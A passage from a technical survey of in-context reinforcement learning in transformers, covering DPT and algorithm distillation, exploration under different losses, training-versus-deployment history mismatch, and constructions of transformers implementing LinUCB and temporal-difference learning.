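The argument from label shares works for any source of labels. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, use this to put algorithm distillation (AD) and DPT into one framework. A context algorithm plays the training tasks, and an expert recommends an action at every step. The expert may have access to more than the network does, such as the later part of the record or the task itself. With enough data, the network learns the expert's recommendations averaged over everything it cannot observe:

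$$\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(\cdot \mid D_{t-1}, s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Alg}_E(\cdot \mid D_T, \tau) \,\big|\, D_{t-1}, s_t\big].$$

Here $D_{t-1}$ is the record so far, $D_T$ the complete record and $\tau$ the task.

In DPT the expert knows the task and names its best action, and averaging over the tasks that remain possible produces Thompson sampling. In AD the expert is the recorded player, who chose each action from the earlier history alone, so there is nothing left to average over and the network copies the player. Suppose the player in the two-task bandit follows UCB, which tries each arm once before it compares them. After arm 1 fails, UCB always pulls arm 2, so the ideal AD network gives arm 1 a probability of 0, while the ideal DPT network gives it 0.25. A network trained on a poor player would copy the poor play, however many histories it was trained on.

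Lin, Bai and Mei also consider an expert that does not know the task but can read the whole record, including what happened after the point the network has reached. This is closer to what someone could do with real logs. They prove that the trained network is close to Thompson sampling if the distribution of the expert's labels is close to the posterior given the full record.

This condition is strict. In the two-task bandit, suppose each record consists of a pull of arm 1 followed by a pull of arm 2, and arm 1 has just failed. Arm 2 will succeed with probability 0.7, which lowers the probability that arm 1 is better to 1/7, or fail with probability 0.3, which brings it back to 0.5. An expert who draws labels with these probabilities names arm 1 in $0.7 \times 1/7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ of cases, which is the right share. An expert who always names the likelier arm, and tosses a coin when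 they are equally likely, names arm 1 in 0.15 of cases. The second expert's labels are more often correct, but the network trained on them explores too little.

For linear bandits, Lin, Bai and Mei extend the regret bound to a DPT trained on a finite number $n$ of records. Their bound for $T$ rounds has a term of order $d\sqrt{T}\log(Td)$, plus a term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and grows with the mismatch between the training contexts and those that Thompson sampling would produce.

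### Squared and absolute error

A network that sets a price or steers a motor often outputs a single number instead of a probability for each action. The training loss is then usually the squared or absolute difference between this number and the best action. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, worked out what these losses favour. The average squared error is lowest at the posterior mean of the best action, and the average absolute error at its median. Suppose a seller's record leaves two possibilities: the best price is 10 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4. The ideal outputs are:

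| Loss | Ideal output | Price charged |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy over a list of prices | posterior probabilities | 10 in 60% of cases, 20 in 40% |
| Squared error | posterior mean | always 14 |
| Absolute error | posterior median | always 10 |

Only cross-entropy makes the model choose at random, so the model explores automatically. Under the other two rules, the model can learn only from the single choice it makes, and that choice may reveal nothing.

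In the simplest failure, the only unknown is $\gamma$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent chooses a number $a$ between −1 and 1 and receives $\gamma a$ plus noise. The best action is $\gamma$, which earns 1 per round on average. At the start, the posterior mean of the best action is 0, so a network that minimizes squared error chooses 0. The reward is then pure noise, so the posterior doesn't change and the network keeps choosing 0 forever, earning 1 less per round than the best action would. An agent that sampled its action from the posterior would choose 1 or −1 and soon learn from the rewards which is right.

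Wang, Pan and colleagues prove the general point with similar cases. In their pricing example, average demand at price $a$ is either $2 - a$ or $0.8 - 0.2a$, and the best prices are 1 and 2, respectively. A seller who charges the mean of these prices, 1.5, sees average demand of 0.5 in both cases and so never learns which curve is true. Compared with charging the best price, the seller loses 0.25 per round under the first curve and 0.05 under the second.

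Absolute error does a little better. When the two signs of $\gamma$ are equally likely, every action between −1 and 1 has the same average absolute error, so the loss does not favour 0. If the network outputs any action other than 0, the first reward makes one sign more likely, and the posterior median becomes 1 or −1.

Wang, Pan and colleagues still give a good reason to use these losses. They prove that regret is at most a constant times the prediction loss on the histories the model itself produces. The bound holds for cross-entropy in ordinary bandits, squared error in pricing, and absolute error in linear bandits and in a stock-ordering problem. So a model that predicts the best action well also acts well. But the bound is useful only if the loss can get small, and in the example with $\gamma$ the lowest possible squared error stays at 1 in every round because the agent never learns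 anything.

### Can imperfect training supply the exploration?

Wang, Pan and colleagues report that none of their trained networks got stuck in this way. They suggest that a real network never fits the ideal rule exactly, and that its errors act as exploratory noise. For $k$ possible tasks they prove, under some further conditions, a regret bound of order

$$\Delta_{\text{exploit}}\, T + \frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{explore}}}.$$

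The first quantity, $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$, is an upper bound on the reward lost per round because of the errors. The second, $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$, is the least information a round provides for distinguishing the true task from any other.

The example with $\gamma$ shows what this requires. Suppose the network's first action is off by a random amount between $-e$ and $e$, and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1. The average information from that round, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is $2e^2/3$. With $e = 1$ this is 0.67, enough to identify the task in a few rounds. With $e = 0.1$ it is 0.0067, which makes the second term of the bound a hundred times larger if later rounds are no more informative. The actual delay may grow more slowly, because a chance result can move the next action further from 0 and so make it more informative. But the exploration disappears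 as the fit becomes perfect, so if the method relies on errors to explore, it is least safe where training has worked best.

Wang, Pan and colleagues justify their conditions by assuming that new errors are drawn each round, uniformly between −1 and 1 in every coordinate. In the example with $\gamma$, that interval is as wide as the range of allowed actions. But they also show trained networks whose actions nearly match the ideal rule, and errors that small would provide far less information.

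Their experiments do not settle the question either. On linear bandits with four possible tasks, the trained network had lower regret than exact posterior averaging, which they take as a sign that it explores more. But they report training on linear bandits with absolute error, which makes the ideal output the posterior median rather than the mean. This difference in loss could explain the lower regret even if the network fit its target without error. A cleaner test would use squared error on a problem like the one with $\gamma$ and measure whether regret rises as the fit improves.

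Safer remedies are to make the agent take a random action in a small fraction of rounds, as Wang, Pan and colleagues suggest, or to have the network output a distribution over actions and sample from it.

### Information worth paying for

In the eleven-armed bandit from 2016, Thompson sampling never pulled the informative arm, because that arm could not be the best. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example in which the reward lost this way is easy to calculate. With ten ordinary arms, arm $\theta$ gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give 0, and each arm is equally likely to be the best. An extra arm gives $1/(2\theta)$. The rewards have no noise, so a single pull of the extra arm identifies the best one. For example, a reward of 0.125 means that arm 4 is the best.

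The extra arm's reward is at most 0.5, so it is never the best arm and Thompson sampling never pulls it. Thompson sampling tries the ordinary arms one by one. It is equally likely to fail any number of times from 0 to 9 before it finds the best arm, so it loses 4.5 on average. A player who begins with the extra arm loses $1 - 1/(2\theta)$ once, about 0.85 on average, and nothing after that. With 1,000 ordinary arms, the average loss is 499.5 for Thompson sampling and just under 1 for the player who begins with the extra arm.

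The ideal DPT also never pulls the extra arm, because that arm is never the label. If the context policy sometimes pulls it, the network can learn to read the winning arm's number from the payout. It would then use this information perfectly when a fixed context contains it, but would never collect it when gathering its own context.

The extra arm is also the better choice for the next round alone. Its average payout is 0.146, compared with 0.1 for an untried ordinary arm, so a player who considered only the next payout would pull it first. Thompson sampling never pulls it, because it chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is the best, and that probability is zero for the extra arm. Dividing the extra arm's payouts by 50 gives a case that requires planning. The short-sighted player then ignores the arm too, but pulling it once is still worth the 0.997 in payout it gives up.

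Less contrived problems have the same structure. Suppose one of 64 components is active. The agent can put its whole stake on one component or spread it evenly over several, and the payout equals the share on the active one. The best action is to stake everything on the active component, so Thompson sampling tests one component at a time and loses 31.5 on average. Spreading the stake over half of the remaining candidates has the same expected payout in each round but also halves the number of candidates, so the total loss is about 5. Russo and Van Roy also describe a shop that recommends several products at a time to a customer of unknown type. Thompson sampling fills the selection with products for one type, although a mixed selection would identify the type much sooner.

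Their alternative, information-directed sampling, chooses the action probabilities $\pi$ that minimise

$$\frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the expected regret in this round and $g_t$ the expected information about which action is best. With ten ordinary arms, the ratio is 2.49 for trying one of them and 0.32 for the extra arm, so the rule pulls the extra arm. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations it also had lower regret than Thompson sampling on standard bandits, where no arm gives away the answer. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) likewise describes it as often better, and notes that the gain over Thompson sampling can be dramatic. Each step, however, requires an estimate of the information gain, which can be expensive to compute.

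The best possible rule plans ahead. With $k$ rounds left and a record $D$, the most that an agent can expect to earn is

$$V_k(D) = \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + V_{k-1}(D, a, r) \,\big|\, D\,\big], \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

The second term inside the brackets adds the value of what an action's result will make possible later. With two rounds left in the ten-arm example, starting with the extra arm is worth $0.146 + 1 = 1.146$, and starting with any ordinary arm is worth at most 0.34. An agent that always maximises this value is called Bayes-optimal. Computing or even storing its policy is usually infeasible, as Russo and Van Roy note, because the number of possible records grows quickly.

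RL² aims at this rule by training a network through trial and error to maximize total reward. The network can therefore also learn to stop exploring when too few rounds remain to benefit from it. Ortega and colleagues write that training on expert actions gives a Thompson sampler, which is optimal for the prediction loss but not for reward, while training on reward aims at the Bayes-optimal agent. Reward training also taught the networks in the eleven-armed bandit to pull the informative arm first.

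The reward objective is harder to optimise, though. Ortega and colleagues consider a Bayes-optimal policy much harder to learn than Thompson sampling, because nobody can supply the right action as a label. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) found that trained agents with memory behaved much like Bayes-optimal ones on a set of prediction and bandit tasks. It also showed that a Bayes-optimal agent is a fixed point of the training, so training that reaches it will stay there. Training may still fail to reach it, as when RL² fell short on 50-armed bandits.

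Duan and colleagues closed that gap by training on the Gittins index's choices, which suggests a way to combine the two approaches. In Lin, Bai and Mei's framework, the expert can be any player, including one that uses information-directed sampling. A transformer trained on such a player's histories would learn to pull the revealing arm, because that arm would appear among its labels. Generating those histories would require running information-directed sampling, which takes a lot of computation, on thousands of training tasks.

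## Theory: the gap between training histories and the model's own histories

The argument from label shares gives the ideal output for each context but doesn't show how often that context appears in training. A context policy chose the actions in the training histories, whereas online the model reads the results of its own actions. After 100 pulls of a five-armed bandit, a uniformly random policy has pulled each arm about 20 times, while a competent player has probably pulled one arm most of the time. A network trained on the random policy's histories must therefore act on histories with much less even pull counts if it plays well.

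Lee and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, along with possible changes in the tasks and in the states the model visits. Wang, Pan and colleagues write it as two losses. With $f$ as the context policy and $\ell$ as the prediction loss, they are

$$L_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{D \sim f}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(M_\theta(D_{t-1}), a^*\big)\Big], \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{D \sim M_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(M_\theta(D_{t-1}), a^*\big)\Big].$$

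Training lowers $L_f$, but online performance depends on $L$. Published results on the difference between the two seem to conflict. Lee and colleagues prove that a wide range of context policies lead to the same ideal model. Lin, Bai and Mei prove a bound that worsens as the context policy departs from ideal play, and Wang, Pan and colleagues point out that it can worsen exponentially.

### Different players, same ideal model

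Lee and colleagues' result covers context policies that choose each action from the observed history alone. If two such policies can produce the same contexts, they lead to the same ideal model. Random play, Thompson sampling and PPO all qualify. In a bandit, the probability of a context in task $\tau$ is

$$p(D \mid \tau) = \prod_{i} f(a_i \mid D_{i-1})\; p(r_i \mid a_i, \tau).$$

The factors for the player's choices do not contain $\tau$, so they cancel when Bayes' rule compares one task with another.

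In the two-task bandit, the player always switched arms after a failure. Arm 1 failed and arm 2 then succeeded in 448 records, and arm 1 was the label in 64 of these, or one seventh. A player who chooses the second pull by coin toss produces 32 such records from task A, in which arm 1 is better, and 192 from task B. Arm 1 is still the label in one seventh of them, but the model has half as many examples to learn from.

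### How many records it takes

Over a long history, that loss of examples compounds. Lin, Bai and Mei measure it with the distribution ratio

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E(a_t \mid D_{t-1}, s_t)}{\mathrm{Alg}_0(a_t \mid D_{t-1}, s_t)}\right],$$

where $\mathrm{Alg}_0$ is the context policy and $\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}_E$ the player that an ideal network would become, which for DPT is Thompson sampling. The average runs over tasks and over the histories that this ideal player would produce. The ratio is 1 if the two players always choose with the same probabilities, and larger otherwise.

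Suppose the contexts come from uniformly random pulls of five arms, and the expert always picks the same action for a given history, as UCB does with a fixed rule for ties. Each factor is then 1/0.2, or 5. After ten steps the ratio is $5^{10}$, so random play matches all ten of the expert's choices about once in 9.8 million attempts. Thompson sampling randomises its choices, so its ratio grows more slowly at first. For example, pulling one arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1 gives an average factor of 2 per pull, or 1,024 after ten pulls. As Thompson sampling becomes more certain of the best arm, its factor approaches 5.

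For rewards between −1 and 1, Lin, Bai and Mei prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the total expected rewards of the trained network and the ideal player differ by at most

$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training histories, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different functions the network can represent, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best such function, and $c$ is a constant. To hold the first term steady, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $\mathcal{R}$. Adding more histories does not shrink the second term.

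In the ten-step case, $T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}$ is 312,500, but two players' total rewards can differ by at most 20. So even with $\varepsilon = 0$ and the constant and the logarithm set to 1, the bound is no tighter than this maximum until $n$ exceeds 244 million. Wang, Pan and colleagues' tasks last 100 steps, so the corresponding $\mathcal{R}$ is $5^{100}$, a 70-digit number.

These results are compatible because they concern different amounts of data. Lee and colleagues assume a perfect fit on every context, however rare, so a context that appears once in 9.8 million records counts as covered. But 80,000 uniformly random records, as many as they trained on, would contain fewer than 0.01 examples of it on average, so the network's output for that context has to come from what it learned on other contexts. The fit is also imperfect in practice. Chen and colleagues found departures from posterior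 sampling both in contexts the model had gathered and in contexts it had been given.

Even when the ratio is so large that the guarantee is empty, the model may still do well. The ratio compares whole sequences of choices, while the right decision in a bandit depends only on how often each arm was pulled and the rewards it gave. A network that has learned to track these can handle sequences it was not trained on. Lee and colleagues' five-armed DPT never trained on its own histories, yet it performed about as well as Thompson sampling over 500 pulls. The large model in *Vintix II* provides weaker evidence. On tasks it had trained on, it scored only 4.1 percent higher on average with 2,500 transitions supplied in advance than when it started with an empty context and gathered its own. However, that model was already close to its demonstrators' performance in several domains from the first episode,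 so it may not have depended much on the context.

The choice of context policy probably helped Lee and colleagues, because contexts dominated by one randomly chosen arm look roughly like a confident player's history. If one context in ten came from a player who pulled only one randomly chosen arm, at least one context in 50 would be ten straight pulls of arm 3. The arm is chosen without regard to the task, so the ideal model stays the same. Algorithm distillation avoids the problem because the recorded player supplies both the contexts and the labels, which makes the ratio exactly 1.

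### Contexts from a player who knew the answer

One could also make training histories resemble good play by letting a player who knows the task $\tau$ choose the actions. But those choices then depend on $\tau$, so their probabilities no longer cancel and the ideal model changes.

Suppose that in the two-task bandit the first pull is random, and an informed player then always pulls the better arm. If arm 1 fails and the player switches to arm 2, the record must come from task B, whether or not arm 2 pays. The ideal network therefore gives arm 1 a probability of 0. Based on the payouts alone, that probability would be 1/7 if arm 2 paid and 1/2 if it failed.

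This fails badly when the network acts online. After arm 1 fails, the network pulls arm 2 with probability 0.75. If it does, the context now contains a pull that looks like an informed player's choice, so the network never tries arm 1 again. In task A, it then loses 0.4 per round for as long as it plays. Yet its training loss is zero from the third prediction on, and training on more records of the same kind would only strengthen this behavior.

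*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses such errors as "delusions" of sequence models. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's records, but without the prize's location, opens a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. The expert's choice was evidence about the boxes because the expert knew what was in them. The model's choice doesn't depend on the contents, so it is an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$ in causal inference, and only its result should change the model's estimate of the task.

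They also simulate a five-armed bandit. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies by 6 the odds that this arm is best rather than any other given arm. A failure to pay should divide those odds by 3. The pull and the failure together double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in an arm each time it fails.

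Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls with past actions treated as evidence and three with them treated as interventions. With actions as evidence, two of the runs settled on a wrong arm, and in one the model pulled the same arm 19 times although it gave a reward only five times. With actions as interventions, the model tried several arms in every run and ended up mostly on the best one. Three runs are weak evidence, but the odds explain the pattern. Treating actions as evidence does less damage when observations quickly identify the task, because the false evidence then has little effect.

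Reading actions as evidence can help a model when an expert chose some of them. Lee and colleagues trained a second DPT on contexts with varying amounts of expert play and tested it offline on new contexts of that kind. It outperformed the ordinary DPT and behaved much like the lower confidence bound method, which picks the arm whose average reward has the highest plausible minimum and so favours arms with many pulls. Online, where the model fills the context with its own actions, reading them as evidence would produce delusions.

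### Training on the model's own histories

Wang, Pan and colleagues' remedy is to let the unfinished model play during training. Their algorithm has two phases:

1. For the first 50 iterations, draw tasks, let the context policy $f$ play them, label each step with the best action, and train on the result.
2. For the next 80 iterations, draw new tasks. Let $f$ play a third of them, and let the model play the other two thirds with its current weights.
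3. Label each step of all these histories with the best action, train on the mixture, and use the updated model to play in the next iteration.
4. Freeze the weights.

The simulator has access to the hidden task, so it can compute the correct label for any history the model reaches. Generating histories with a transformer is slow, so the second phase uses only 960 per iteration. The model generates 640 of these, and the other 320 come from a pool of a million that $f$ generated beforehand.

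In the main comparison, two transformers learned to set prices for products whose demand depends on six market features. Both trained for 130 iterations, but after iteration 50 one model's training data included histories from $f$. That model had lower regret on 128 new tasks at every later iteration. The same was true for linear bandits, for a stock-ordering problem, and for the original DPT architecture on bandits with 20 arms. Performance on bandits was similar when $f$ supplied 10, 33 or 66 percent of the histories in the second phase, but declined at 90 percent.

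These curves reveal less about the ordinary mismatch than they appear to, because $f$ had access to the best action. It took that action with added noise, always in the first four steps and then with probability $2/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$, so about 64 of the 100 actions in a history were exactly the best ones. A network could lower its training loss by using which arm recurs, or how past prices relate to market conditions, with little use of the payouts. The model without mixed training may have suffered mainly from delusions, which random contexts would not have caused. Wang, Pan and colleagues also tried UCB as the context policy and reached similar final performance, but every run used mixed training. Comparing runs with and without mixed training on UCB contexts would separate the ordinary mismatch from the delusions.

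DAgger, an algorithm from imitation learning, has the same basic design. A student who copies an expert driver sees few examples of a car drifting off the road, so small errors lead to situations the student cannot handle. DAgger lets the student drive and labels each situation the student gets into with the action the expert would take. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues compare it with their own remedy, "counterfactual teaching", in which the model's action enters the history but the loss compares the model's prediction with what the expert would have done. DAgger helps less as the student's imitation improves, because it is meant to correct errors in unfamiliar states. But if the expert knows something the student cannot see, the bias remains however much data there is and however large the network, and training on the student's own actions is necessary.

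Mixed training reduces this bias but does not quite remove it while some contexts still come from an informed player. In the two-task bandit, if the informed player supplies a third of the histories and the model supplies the rest, arm 1 is the label in 37.5 percent of the records where arm 1 and then arm 2 have failed. The correct probability is 50 percent, and the informed player's histories alone give 0 percent. Wang, Pan and colleagues concentrate on the model's own full-length histories in the last 30 iterations, which should bring the network closer to the correct probabilities.

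### A bound without the exponential ratio

Wang, Pan and colleagues also prove a bound for the mixed procedure. Let $\kappa$ be the share of histories from $f$, $\tilde\theta$ the weights of the model that produced the others, and $\hat\theta$ the final weights. Apart from terms that shrink as the number of histories grows, the online loss exceeds the training loss by at most a constant times

$$\kappa\,T\,W_1\big(f, \hat\theta\big) + (1-\kappa)\,T\,W_1\big(\tilde\theta, \hat\theta\big).$$

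$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the histories that two players produce, averaged over tasks. It measures how far one set of histories would have to shift, on average, to match the other. If the model changes little between its last rounds of play and the end of training, the second distance is small, and a lower $\kappa$ gives a tighter bound. With $\kappa = 1$, the distance between $f$ and the final model gets all the weight.

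The distribution ratio multiplies from step to step, but no term in this expression does. The proof avoids this multiplication by assuming that similar histories lead to similar losses, which allows the network to generalise from one history to another. A constant sets how similar the losses must be, and Wang, Pan and colleagues admit that it could be very large for a transformer. They do not offer the bound as a prediction of test error. The bound gives a reason to train on recent histories from the model, but it does not estimate how many are enough.

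Another risk is that such training never settles, because each update changes the data for the next. This is a case of performative prediction, in which predictions influence the data they are about, as when an app's users react to its forecasts. Earlier work on performative prediction showed that repeated retraining can oscillate. Wang, Pan and colleagues saw no oscillation and argue that a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data need not oscillate. The model's play changes which histories occur, but the correct share of each label for any given history stays the same, so the ideal model is the same in every round of training.

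That argument repeats the invariance result and has the same limit. If the mixture includes an informed player, the label shares for a history depend on how often each player produces that history, so the target can change as the model changes. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader problem, in which people's outcomes respond to predictions. In its worst case, outcomes in the training sample misleadingly match the predictions, while outcomes in the wider population go against them. Even so, the paper finds that retraining on samples the predictions have already distorted can improve the guarantees.

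### Later remedies, with and without a simulator

Later work has extended training on the model's own play. *OMGPT* (2025) applies the two-phase algorithm to a general framework for operational decisions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) builds on the analysis of delusions and shows in experiments that enough further training on interactions with the environment overcomes them without expert labels. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) trains language models on their own trajectories from many groups of tasks and reports that the skills often carry over to groups left out of training. Moeini and colleagues note that return-trained methods such as RL² usually train through online interaction, so these methods have less need of a remedy.

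All these approaches need an environment in which the model can act during training, and fixed logs do not provide one. If the model chooses an action other than the logged one, the log does not record what would have happened next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues point out that one cannot switch to another logged history that contains the chosen action, because that history may come from a different task. Even a log with every possible sequence would not solve this, and in 2021 they considered the problem open.

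*In-Context Curiosity* (2025) adds a further round of prediction to pretraining to encourage exploration in DPTs trained on biased offline data. On bandits, this narrowed the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but the paper concludes that the method "cannot fully replace exploration" and that the limits of offline data remain the main obstacle.

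## Theory: which algorithms a transformer can represent and training can find

The results so far assume that the network can at least approximately represent the rule it should learn. A transformer performs a fixed number of fairly simple operations per decision, so it is not obvious that it can run UCB or Thompson sampling. Even if some weights would let it do so, gradient descent may find others, which may work only on tasks like those in training. It is easy to mistake a proof about representation, training or generalization for a proof about the other two.

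### Gradient descent inside the layers

Lin, Bai and Mei show what a transformer can represent by writing down suitable weights by hand. Their main example is the linear bandit. If the vector $a$ holds an arm's features, the arm's mean payout is $\langle a, w^*\rangle$, with unknown weights $w^*$. LinUCB estimates these weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

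$$w_t = \arg\min_w \sum_{j<t} \big(r_j - \langle a_j, w\rangle\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2.$$

It then pulls the arm with the highest score

$$\langle a, w_t\rangle + \alpha\sqrt{a^\top A_t^{-1} a}, \qquad A_t = \lambda I + \sum_{j<t} a_j a_j^\top.$$

The square root is large for arms whose features differ from those of the arms pulled so far.

The exact solution requires inverting a matrix, but gradient descent needs only sums over past pulls, and attention computes sums over earlier positions. To the vector $h_i$ at position $i$, an attention layer adds

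$$\sum_m \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j\le i} \sigma\big(\langle Q_m h_i, K_m h_j\rangle\big)\, V_m h_j.$$

The sum over $m$ runs over the layer's heads, each with its own matrices $Q_m$, $K_m$ and $V_m$. Here $\sigma(x) = \max(x, 0)$ takes the place of the usual softmax. The construction reserves some entries of the latest vector for the current estimate $\hat w$, which starts at zero. One layer then carries out one step of gradient descent:

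1. The matrix $Q$ extracts $(\hat w, 1)$ from the latest position, and $K$ extracts $(a_j, -r_j)$ from each past pull. Their product, $\langle a_j, \hat w\rangle - r_j$, is the prediction error for that pull.
2. The matrix $V$ supplies $-\eta a_j$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The layer therefore adds up the features of all past pulls, weighted by their errors.
3. Since $\sigma$ removes negative errors, another head repeats the calculation with the signs reversed. Together they give the full error, because $\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x) = x$.
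4. One more head uses the position codes to attend only to the latest position, and subtracts a small multiple of $\hat w$ to account for the penalty.

Suppose arms with features $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ have given rewards of 0.6 and 1.0, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.4$. Each round takes up two positions, one for the list of available arms and one for the pull, so after these two rounds the network is at position 5. One layer moves the estimate from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.128, 0.080)$, and the next moves it to $(0.224, 0.140)$. The exact ridge estimate is $(0.509, 0.327)$, and getting within 0.01 of it takes 15 layers.

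For $T$ rounds, plain gradient descent can need a number of layers proportional to $T$, because a long record may determine some weights much more precisely than others. Accelerated gradient descent, which carries part of each step into the next, reduces this to about $\sqrt{T}$. Other heads in the same layers can compute $A_t^{-1}a$ for every arm in parallel. The resulting network follows a softened version of LinUCB, which usually picks the arm with the highest score but gives every arm some probability.

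Thompson sampling also needs a matrix square root. If the prior and the noise are both normal, so is the posterior over $w^*$. Its mean is a ridge estimate, and its covariance is proportional to the inverse of a matrix like $A_t$. A sample from the posterior is the mean plus a matrix square root of the covariance times independent noise, so the probability that each arm is the best depends on that square root. Lin, Bai and Mei approximate the square root with a Padé decomposition, a sum of terms that contain inverses but no roots, and accelerated gradient descent can approximate the inverses.

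For MDPs with few states, they construct a network that exactly reproduces a softened version of UCB-VI. UCB-VI counts how often each action has led from each state to each other state, and uses the counts to estimate the transition probabilities. It adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and then plans backwards from the last step of the episode.

| Algorithm | Layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
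| LinUCB, $A$ arms, $T$ rounds | about $\sqrt{T}$ | at most $4A$ |
| Thompson sampling, same tasks | about $\sqrt{T}$ | about $A\,T^{1/4}$ |
| UCB-VI, $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode | $2H + 8$ | of order $HS^2A$ |

Entries marked "about" leave out logarithms and task-dependent constants. For Dark Room, the UCB-VI network would have 208 layers, and $HS^2A$ is five million.

Trained networks can work with far fewer layers than the proofs require. Lin, Bai and Mei trained an eight-layer transformer on LinUCB's histories, with ten arms, five features, $\lambda = 1$ and 200 rounds. For these settings, their proof requires about 98 layers, times a logarithmic factor, just to compute the ridge estimate. The eight-layer network still had almost the same regret as LinUCB, so it must use a shorter calculation or an approximation that is good enough for typical histories.

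The constructed networks work for every possible history, but the trained ones did poorly in early experiments when the rewards shifted or the run lasted longer than in training. So training may not produce a general algorithm even when the network can represent one. The constructions also do not favour any of the three accounts of what the network has learned, because they include one Bayesian method and two that use no prior.

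### Temporal-difference learning

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, called the LinUCB and UCB-VI constructions "overly complicated" and saw no evidence that any training produces them. They turned to an easier problem, policy evaluation, which means estimating how much reward a fixed policy will collect from each state. A reward $k$ steps away counts with weight $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. Temporal-difference (TD) learning starts from a rough estimate $V$. After a move from state $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it changes $V(s)$ in proportion to the TD error

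$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

The network uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Each position in the input holds a state's features, the next state's features times $\gamma$, and the reward. With the right weights, each layer changes only the reward entry, which then equals the TD error under the current value estimate. One layer corresponds to one TD step over the whole context.

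For example, suppose state A leads to state B with no reward, B leads to the end with a reward of 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. With full-size steps, the first layer sets $V(B)$ to 1 and leaves $V(A)$ at 0, and the second layer sets $V(A)$ to 0.9. If states share no features, information about a reward moves back one step per layer, so a shallow network of this kind cannot take distant rewards into account.

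Training did find these weights. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer network, with the same weights in every layer, on 4,000 random versions of a small standard problem called Boyan's chain. The network was trained only to estimate values accurately, yet its learned matrices closely matched the constructed ones up to scale, on average over 30 runs. They did not match when every training task had the same transition probabilities or the same features. This is consistent with Kirsch and colleagues' image experiments, in which a network trained on too few tasks memorised them.

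The accompanying proof is weaker than the experiment. It covers one layer and shows that once the weights are in a certain set, training keeps them there on average. It does not show that training reaches that set, and some weights in the set do not implement TD.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) extended the theory to many layers in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that the TD weights are a global minimum of the training loss, and that with these weights the error in the value estimates goes to zero as the number of layers grows. To simplify the proof, they gave the network a context that lists every state once, with the exact average of the features that follow it, whereas a real record contains only samples. There may also be other global minima, and gradient descent may not reach this one.

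Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which converts similarity scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, showed that such a network can also run a form of TD. The update for a state $s$ after layer $l$ is

$$v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \delta_k\, K(s_{k-1}, s),$$

where $\delta_k$ is the TD error of the $k$-th transition, $s_{k-1}$ the state it started from, and $K$ the attention weight. A surprise in one state therefore also changes the estimates for similar states.

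If every state appears in the context, the error shrinks by a constant factor per layer, down to a remainder that depends on the context's length. But the proof requires more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of each state's attention to be on visits to that state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this leaves less than 5 percent for learning from similar states. The construction also needs a fixed operation that shifts stored values by one position, which ordinary transformers do not have.

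Xie and colleagues prove that these weights, too, minimise a training loss, but only in the limit where the context becomes infinitely long and then the network infinitely deep. For a network with $L$ layers and a context of $n$ transitions, their bound contains a term proportional to $L(2+\gamma)^{2L}/n$. With 15 layers and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about $10^{15}/n$, which makes the bound useless in practice at that depth. In experiments, however, three-layer networks trained on Boyan's chain learned weights with the signs of the TD error, positive for the reward and the next state's value and negative for the current state's value. These signs appeared only after attention had become fairly concentrated.

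### Convergence when a teacher supplies the update

An agent that only evaluates a policy never improves it. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, study two classical algorithms that do:

- **SARSA** estimates the value of each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes takes a random one, and corrects the estimates with the TD error of the actions it took.
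- **Actor-critic** methods keep two sets of weights. The critic estimates the value of each state, and the actor makes an action more likely when a positive TD error follows it.

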